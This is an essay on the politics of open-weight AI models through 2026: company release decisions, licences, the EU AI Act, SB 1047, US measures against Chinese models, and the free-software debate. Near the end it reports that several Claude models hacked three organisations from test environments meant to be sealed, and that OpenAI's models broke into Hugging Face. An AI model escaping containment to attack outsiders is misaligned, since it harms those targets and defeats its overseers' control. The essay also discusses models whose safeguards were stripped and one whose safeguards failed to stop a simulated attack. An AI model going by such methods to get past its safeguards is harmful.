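A slightly different theory fits Meta's behavior better, which is that a company publishes a model once it has a better one to sell. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with additional safety training. By October Meta also had version 1.3 and a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, which it had announced a few days before. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched 1.3 in September, it wouldn't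 say whether it would release the weights. Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that month, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

Customers who wanted a strong open model already had several. Lambert places Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Meta therefore gave up less revenue by publishing Muse Spark Open than its training cost might suggest.

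The safety explanation can also be made to fit. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and published a later version in October, which the danger from the model's abilities alone can't explain. But the October model had extra safety training, and Kimi K3 had come out in between, so Meta's weights could probably have added less harm to what was already possible with available models. There is no publicly known case in which publishing was clearly good for Meta's business and Meta refused because of a test result. Such a case would help tell the two explanations apart. One might appear, because Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them.

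### OpenAI's open models

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse, then published it. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access instead and gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, the models were so large and expensive to run that few outside bigger companies could have used them, and a service would make it easier to respond to misuse. All three reasons favoured selling access, so nobody could tell from the decision which one mattered most.

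In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. Within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course wasn't the top priority. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under Apache 2.0. Altman said he was excited for people to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

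Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. Meta did something similar in October 2026, releasing a free model and a better, paid one in the same week.

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss earlier that summer but postponed it in July for more safety testing, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. In those tests, described earlier, Wallace and colleagues found that even copies trained for misuse stayed below OpenAI's danger level. This was a serious precaution, and the results could have stopped the release. Since they didn't, nobody knows whether OpenAI would have cancelled a launch it wanted.

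Petropoulos and colleagues also object that OpenAI set the standard itself and that nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it. A year later OpenAI was still supporting both sides. It signed the open-weights letter while selling closed models, and its researchers helped write a petition for international tools to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

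DeepSeek seems to be the best example of a company keeping its word. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that it would not switch to closed models. He thought secrecy would protect a company only briefly in a field changing so fast. He also called open source more a matter of culture than business, because engineers take pride in work that others build on and want to join a company that lets them share it. DeepSeek has continued to publish weights.

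Liang's reasons are partly practical and partly pride in sharing, and neither requires believing that users have a right to the weights. When he made the promise, the hedge fund that his company grew out of was paying for its research, so the company had no outside investors to repay. DeepSeek's record shows that a company can keep publishing for years without talking about users' rights, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would do if openness became expensive.

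Moonshot had more to gain from a change of policy. Its Kimi chatbot had lost users after DeepSeek's success, and Reuters described its release of Kimi K2 in July 2025 as an attempt to reclaim its position in the market. The licence's only extra requirement was that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name.

By October 2026 Moonshot's models were among the strongest that anyone could download. Hosting companies could earn money from such models without paying for their development, much as cloud providers had done with Redis. Lambert reports that prominent open developers have begun requiring large companies to get a separate licence, to negotiate a share of what hosts earn, and links this to Moonshot. Moonshot changed its terms but kept the weights available, so it does not fit a simple division between open and closed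 developers.

The table sets the reasons beside the circumstances.

| Decision | Reason given | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta publishes Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Control for developers, competition, safety through scrutiny | Sells no access to models |
| Meta says it will be careful about open releases, July 2025 | New safety concerns | Llama 4 has disappointed; spending heavily on a new laboratory |
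| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Wider access, American values | GPT-5 two days away; DeepSeek popular |
| DeepSeek promises to stay open, July 2024 | Culture, recruitment, secrecy soon fails | Hedge fund pays for research |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Benefits for everyone, progress in safety research | Stronger closed models available; Chinese open models ahead |

### Competition, cost and regulation

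Every decision in the table is consistent with self-interest, but that is partly because it's easy to find an interest after the fact. Each of the more specific explanations fits some of the decisions but not others.

Competition is a good explanation of OpenAI's return, and it helps to explain Meta's. Leaving aside Muse Spark Open and another American model announced that week, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that beat the best Western one. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its work away and more to gain from outside developers. But Meta was also behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed.

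The expense of the new laboratory could explain why Meta became cautious in 2025, but it doesn't explain why Meta later published Muse Spark Open, since the money had still been spent. Once a company has trained a model, the relevant cost of publishing it is the revenue the company expects to lose, which falls as the model ages.

Regulation may affect small models more than large ones. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The law therefore gives Meta a reason to open a model like Muse Glimmer but little reason to open its most powerful ones. American politics probably mattered more. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the new policy gives Meta an argument for government support, as well as setting it apart from competitors and reassuring investors.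 Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offers a simpler explanation, that running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted control of their models.

Zuckerberg's moral language may also have made it harder for Meta to drop its plan to resume open releases, though it can't have been the source of the plan. He wrote in July and August that superintelligence must not belong to a few companies, and he would have looked ridiculous if Meta had then published nothing. Meta released the weights after these essays, but Axios had already reported the plan in April.

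### Whether safety warnings changed what developers did

Safety warnings could change whether a company publishes a model, or only how. The evidence for the second is much better.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example. Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

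$$\frac{90.5 - 81}{90.5 - 33} = \frac{9.5}{57.5} \approx 0.17$$

Moonshot deserves some credit for deliberately accepting a lower score, when developers usually advertise high ones. But the new model still scored almost two and a half times as high as the old one, so anyone who was worried about the old model has more reason to worry now. Leaving out dangerous material worked much better in the biology experiments described earlier, probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and repair faults in programs has learned most of what it needs to find and exploit them, and no developer will remove programming from a model it sells to programmers.

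Moonshot's motive is also uncertain. Three months earlier, British and American government testers had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack, and the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Moonshot would have had reason to want a safer model whether it cared about victims of hacking or about keeping its American customers.

Meta took similar steps. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. If Lambert is right about which model it started from, the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point. Meta published detailed results with the weights but had not yet published the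 full evaluation report, so outside experts could not study the report until it was too late to affect the decision to release the model.

OpenAI accepted a delay, Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score, and Meta may have accepted a slightly weaker model. These sacrifices were real but modest, and all three companies published the weights.

Petropoulos and colleagues write that within weeks of OpenAI releasing gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. The two companies may have tested their models privately, but users could not verify this.

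Safety practices showed a similar pattern in 2025. In July that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, graded seven leading developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), the developers in the group best known for open weights, did not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but no Chinese developers.

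The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. Z.ai helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues, and Meta now reports measuring an open release against its own framework. But OpenAI's misuse tests were still the only ones of their kind that Casper and colleagues knew of. This evidence doesn't show a trend, because it covers different things. A framework is a plan for responding to test results, and a company can publish a good one without publishing any results.

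### What happens to the licence

Meta released its small model and its large one on very different terms. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence allows almost anything. Muse Spark Open has a licence of its own which, by Lambert's account, includes these conditions:

- products that use the model must display "Built with Muse"
- companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta
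- users must accept a policy on acceptable use
- the conditions also cover modified models and the text the model produces

Neither the FSF nor OSI would accept such a licence as free or open source. The terms also show fairly precisely which benefits Meta wants to keep. A student or small company can use the model for free, but a large hosting company that wants to sell access to it has to negotiate. Only one of the four conditions, the acceptable use policy, is mainly about harm, and someone planning a crime can ignore it, which is also a weakness of "Responsible AI" licences.

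Many well-meaning people will probably ignore the other conditions. Lambert writes that almost nobody complied with similar requirements to display a name, and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Larger studies of Hugging Face suggest that licence terms often disappear as people adapt models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced the family trees of about 1.86 million models on the site. Fine-tuned models tended to have more permissive licences than the models they were based on, often in violation of the original terms. Their descriptions also tended to be shorter and to rely more on templates, so a developer's warnings can disappear along with the licence terms.

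Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced models into software on GitHub in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and put the application under a permissive licence. That figure probably overstates deliberate violations, because a programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code while the model inside keeps its original terms, and may have forgotten to mention those terms. The next user is still likely to read the application's licence and assume it covers the model too.

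People also remove the safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face for models modified in this way. In tests, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified models complied with 80%. Hundreds of these modified models are versions of gpt-oss, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Meta's additional safety training will help against people who use Muse Spark Open unmodified, but the people most likely to misuse the model have the most reason to modify it.

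## How "open" and "safe" became opposing camps in policy

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and Moonshot took hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though no government required either step. Since 2023 people have argued about whether governments should require such precautions or stop developers from publishing some weights. Supporters of open weights have claimed from the beginning that openness makes AI safer, although journalists often describe one camp for openness and another for safety. That description fits some of the events.

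### A protest and a reply

On 29 September 2023 a small group protested outside Meta's offices in San Francisco. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 that July, and the protesters called this "irreversible proliferation" because nobody could take the copies back. They had no models of their own to sell, and their organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted closed laboratories to pause as well.

A month later, on the eve of a British government summit on AI safety, Mozilla published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight company control could protect society. They expected openness to help independent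 researchers find dangers and new companies compete.

Neither event changed a law. Both groups talked about safety but disagreed about whether giving outsiders the weights prevents more harm than it causes. The protesters worried mainly about future models that could do enormous damage. Many of Mozilla's signatories worried at least as much about the harm AI was already doing and about a few companies controlling it.

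### Europe's threshold

In 2023 the European Union was writing its AI Act and had to decide which rules open models should follow. That July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others asked lawmakers not to treat volunteers who share a model like companies that sell one. They gained powerful allies in November, when France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for general-purpose models. The three governments had in mind European companies such as Mistral, a French developer that published its models' weights.

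The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

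A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the larger model in the first generation of Apertus, this gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

which is a little below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and slightly more training text, comes to about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, well above it.

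The compromise gave both sides part of what they wanted. Small open models got lighter rules than small closed ones, and the most powerful models got the same rules whether they were open or closed. This also gave companies a legal reason to call their models open source, so the dispute over what the term means has practical consequences.

### The American government decides to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public for comments and received more than 300. Its report came out on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter defending open source AI.

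The NTIA used marginal risk as its measure and concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and keep the ability to act.

People who favoured open weights could reasonably call this a victory, but the recommendation was based on the models of 2024 and depended on continued monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open weights much more warmly, partly to get the rest of the world to build on American models.

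### SB 1047

California came closer to a binding rule. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and be able to shut a model down.

A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so critics said the bill would end open releases of large models. Wiener changed the shutdown requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control. Meta could still have been responsible if somebody fine-tuned its published weights and caused a disaster. Responsibility would have passed to that person only if they had spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning.

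The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised concerns about its effect on open source.

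OpenAI also opposed the bill, although it sold closed models and could have gained if the law had discouraged Meta from publishing strong free ones. It said Congress should make such rules. The bill would also have imposed duties on OpenAI, which may have mattered more to the company than any trouble for Meta.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. His reasons had little to do with open weights. But after months of hearing that a safety bill would destroy open source, many people in the industry saw safety and open source as opposing causes. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

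### What Kimi K3 changed

Until July 2026, Americans mostly argued about whether American companies should publish model weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised a different question because it was Chinese and nearly as good as the best American models. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it squeezed a year of policy argument into a single news cycle.

On 20 July Axios reported on measures the Trump administration had considered, which ChinaTechNews summarises in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026). Officials were thinking of security warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. The previous year the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of organisations that Americans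 need a licence to supply.

ChinaTechNews writes that listing a laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology, which seems too strong. Hugging Face had just used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, although Z.ai was already on the list under its older name, Zhipu. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading free weights doesn't involve sending the company anything.

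The same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning officials about the risks of powerful open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect large companies from competitors. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, nine months before Kimi K3.

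The charge was plausible, since both companies would earn more if customers had fewer free alternatives. But they wanted different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic had endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months for catastrophic risks and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to ask for fines it might have to pay itself, unless it could afford the tests and smaller developers couldn't. The episode therefore doesn't settle whether the charge was true.

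Some opponents of restrictions had no models to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", and asked for a national system for testing new models quickly.

### Five days in July

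In a letter published on Friday 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, left to defend a business model that Google and OpenAI also still depended on. Sacks again accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

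On Monday the 27th Nvidia and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for computer security. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that Nvidia contributed software for testing and auditing AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft offered a system that uses several models to look for exploitable faults in programs, and that Hugging Face offered a safer file format for weights. The members also planned to explain to policymakers why security needs open models, so the alliance was partly a lobbying group.

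OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the alliance's founders, which Tech Brew took as a sign of a growing split. Both had been willing to work with Nvidia on security before. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists all three as founders of the Coalition for Secure AI. That group worked on securing AI applications, and its members didn't have to agree about open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic may have stayed out of the newer alliance because of what it said about openness, but they may also not have been invited or not have needed the tools.

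Amodei published his statement the same day, denying that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. On Tuesday the 28th, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing "automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. The petition had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* appeared, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the companies themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also endorsed it.

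The signatories explained that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer everyone to slow down, but the first to do so loses customers to the others. A government can change that by making them all slow down at once.

Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow development. In the space of five days, OpenAI had signed a letter against early restrictions on open models and then endorsed a request for the means to restrict AI development in general.

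A person could want today's open models left alone and still want a way to slow down if AI research begins to run itself. These goals would conflict only once a model that can do AI research is available for download, because anyone with enough chips could then run it, and a government would find it much harder to control the pace of research.

### What the government did

On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies a system for testing new models before release. American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the tests were voluntary and meant for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Officials didn't plan to publish the details. Open models might have to go through the tests later if their abilities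 improved sharply.

The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A test before release matters more for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. A test based on ability would have let through the American open models of the time anyway, which undercuts the best argument for exempting them, that they were well behind the closed models and so less dangerous.

It also counts against the charge of regulatory capture. Closed developers writing the rules would be unlikely to have exempted their open competitors from testing while remaining subject to it themselves. The harshest measure of that summer also fell on a closed developer. Axios reports that after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw, export controls forced it to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

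Chinese models got different treatment. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on using Chinese weights | American companies | None |
| Government tests before release | Closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities | Voluntary; American open weights exempt |
| Limits on remote use of American AI chips | Chinese developers, and data centres that serve them | In force since November |
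| Ban on many Chinese models in defence | The Defense Department | In a Senate version of the annual defence bill |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal agencies | Agencies and companies that sell them software | Bill introduced in October |
| Support for American open models | Developers and users | Bill before Congress |

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the two proposed bans. The Senate's ban would cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, including "derivative models" made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling them. The other, the China FIREWALL Act, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. An American company that built its product on Kimi could therefore lose its government customers, even if it ran the weights entirely on its own machines.

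By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had passed different versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security didn't include open weights (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

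The chip rule may affect open weights more than any of these bills. Chinese developers had been using American chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

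Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between models if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Americans can still download the models Moonshot publishes, but it may publish half as many.

Neither camp got everything it wanted. The letter's signatories avoided restrictions on publishing or downloading weights. Amodei got tighter control of chips, though many in Congress had wanted that for years anyway, and he didn't get mandatory tests for open and closed models alike. Dealing with distillation mostly fell to the companies. In October Anthropic said that, with its new defences, others could extract 90 to 99 percent less of its models' reasoning, and Sacks suggested that such defences made government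 action less urgent.

### An American kind of openness

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They had begun investigating in April, well before Kimi K3, with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their chairmen compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

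The companies in the investigation used Chinese models for the reasons the letter's signatories gave. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash said it could stop using most of the models fairly easily, but estimated that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, would take six months.

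The chairmen treat this as a dangerous dependence. It is certainly a drawback, but the comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company with the weights on its own servers doesn't rely on the developer to keep the model running. The chairmen's stronger point is about access to future models. Some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models, so DoorDash could keep the models it has but might not get better ones.

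Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models. The recommendations would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. So the chairmen accept that cheap, adaptable weights are useful but object to those from China.

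One would expect this of officials who found the letter's argument about American leadership more convincing than the rest. The letter probably didn't persuade them, since they were already investigating. But it gave them no reason to defend a Chinese model, whereas the FSF's argument would, because a user's freedom to change a program doesn't depend on who wrote it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in a difficult position because he had called Chinese open models "excellent" (Fortune, 2026), which put him closer to Beijing's view of openness than to that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

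The safety part of the House report fits poorly with its recommendations. The chairmen cite an attack in the autumn of 2026 on several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. These are close to the "real and demonstrated harms" that the letter's signatories wanted to see before accepting new protections. But such an attacker doesn't need a federal contract, and could just as easily use an American model whose safeguards were equally easy to remove. In July, Amodei had made the same objection to a ban.

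### Organisations that fit neither camp

If there really were two camps, you could predict an organisation's position on the other decisions from its position on one. The table compares three decisions.

| Organisation | SB 1047, 2024 | Open-weights letter, 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Opposed | Signed | Some employees signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed late | Some employees signed |
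| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed late | Employees signed, company endorsed it |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Didn't sign | Employees signed, company endorsed it |
| EleutherAI | Raised concerns | Signed | Not a frontier laboratory |

The first two columns fit the idea of two camps, with Anthropic alone on one side. Elon Musk, who is not in the table, is an exception because he supported SB 1047 and his company SpaceX signed the letter. The petition doesn't fit, because employees of all four companies signed it.

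OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. Within about a week, it warned officials about open weights, signed the letter defending them, stayed out of Nvidia's alliance and helped shape the petition's wording. Axios describes Altman as trying to keep the advantages of openness while building an emergency brake. A less generous reading is that OpenAI wanted to be on good terms with everyone who might write the rules. The same article reports that Altman wants to leave the decisions to government, which fits both readings.

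EleutherAI and Goodfire also signed the letter, although both do work that safety advocates value. Researchers at EleutherAI worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which kept knowledge of biological threats out of open models. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its researchers can do this with any published weights without asking the developer. Such organisations need open weights for their safety research, so they could sign without accepting Nvidia's reasons. They might well support tests before release, which the letter doesn't rule out.

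Anthropic doesn't fit the opposite camp very well either. In its statement, it opposes a ban, agrees with much of the letter, and accepts the letter's proposal to deal with distillation through targeted legal measures. Amodei wanted tests to settle the claims he disputed.

Many of these organisations might have supported a policy with no ban, tests for the most capable models of both kinds, and exemptions for the rest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar on 14 July, ten days before the letter. He suggested that an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision test the strongest models before release, and that testing be voluntary at first. Google apparently saw no contradiction between this proposal and the letter, which it then signed.

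### Whether the messages caused the split

The words themselves may have contributed to the split. "Open" and "safe" sound like opposites when people use them to name two sides, just as Stallman thought that "free" and "open" competed for the same place in people's minds. Someone who hears every week that safety rules threaten open models may oppose a rule without reading it.

Much of the evidence supports a simpler explanation, that the organisations already had different interests. Nvidia sold chips and Anthropic sold access to closed models long before July 2026. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the main companies had taken much the same sides over SB 1047. DoorDash, which depended on Chinese weights, signed the letter. Interests don't predict every signature, since Airbnb and Anysphere also used Chinese models but aren't on Microsoft's list of signatories.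 However, Congress had been investigating both companies since April, and they may not have wanted the attention.

Commercial interests explain the companies' positions better than everyone else's. The protesters outside Meta had nothing to sell, and neither did many of the people who signed Mozilla's statement a month later. The two groups disagreed because they had different beliefs about which dangers were likely. Better campaign wording wouldn't have removed that disagreement, though evidence about the dangers might have.

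The best sign that messages had some effect is that OpenAI and Google went from abstaining to signing over the weekend of 25 July. Their products and customers were the same on Monday as on Friday, but dozens of other companies had signed and the press was naming those that hadn't. Public pressure can evidently get a company to sign, though it may not change much else, since Tech Brew reported that Monday that OpenAI had been lobbying privately for tighter restrictions.

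Drafts of the letter could help show whether the division in July came from its wording or from the companies' interests. The wording would explain the division if Anthropic and Nvidia had both accepted a version that also supported tests for the strongest models. A refusal by Nvidia, because tests might delay the models that create demand for its chips, would point to interests instead. Nobody has published such drafts or said whether any negotiation took place.

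An experiment could also separate the two. Researchers could show the same testing bill to people who work for open and closed developers, calling it an "AI safety bill" for a random half of each group and giving it only a number for the others. With invented results, support might look like this:

| Who is asked | "AI safety bill" | Number only |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of open developers | 30% | 55% |
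| Staff of closed developers | 75% | 70% |
| Difference | 45 points | 15 points |

Here the label would account for 30 of the 45 points between the groups, and the other 15 would reflect interests and beliefs they already had. If the gap were 45 points in both columns, changing the words would not narrow it.

The experiment would miss slower effects, because everyone in the industry has heard years of argument about "open" and "safe" and may recognise the bill whatever it is called. State politics might give a better test. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development (New York State Assembly, 2026). If one state debates such an agreement as a safety measure and another as a way to protect open competition, the same companies will have to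 respond to both. Their lobbying records would show whether the label changed what they were willing to accept.

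## Should AI safety keep its ethical case separate?

After the 1998 split, supporters of free software and open source disagreed about their reasons but still wanted mostly the same programs published. Whether Stallman or Raymond persuaded a company, its customers could get the source code and much the same freedoms. Stallman writes that this is why people from the two groups "often work together on practical projects".

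People who argue about AI models disagree about what should be published. Whether they should follow Stallman's advice to keep the ethical case separate depends partly on their position.

### Who is in Stallman's position

For campaigners for user freedom, a more capable closed model is no substitute for an open one, just as a more reliable closed program was no answer to Stallman. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks a closed chatbot for help, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. She avoids both problems by running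 a model on her own laptop.

But Gladstein relies on a commercial ally. He calls Jensen Huang the "loudest champion" of open weights, and reports that when Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, people in the industry feared that the company's support would weaken. Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face. The dissident can keep using the model she has, but her access to newer ones may depend on whether Nvidia still finds openness useful.

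Safety advocates who favour openness fit Stallman's position only partly. Replying to Amodei's July statement, antirez, the programmer who created Redis, said that AI may soon be very dangerous but that open weights are the mildest of the risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff tested a new model. He also pointed out that a single disloyal employee could leak a closed model. Events have given him some support. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

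Support of this kind depends on the facts staying as they are. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has driven technical progress for decades and helps researchers study what happens inside models. The writer wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, as they were then. If open models began to catch up, the writer would require a waiting period before release so that others could prepare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) now puts the gap at about four months, so someone who still held this view should probably be asking for the waiting period.

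A safety advocate like this has a moral goal but supports openness for its results, as Raymond did. Stallman would support openness regardless of the size of the gap.

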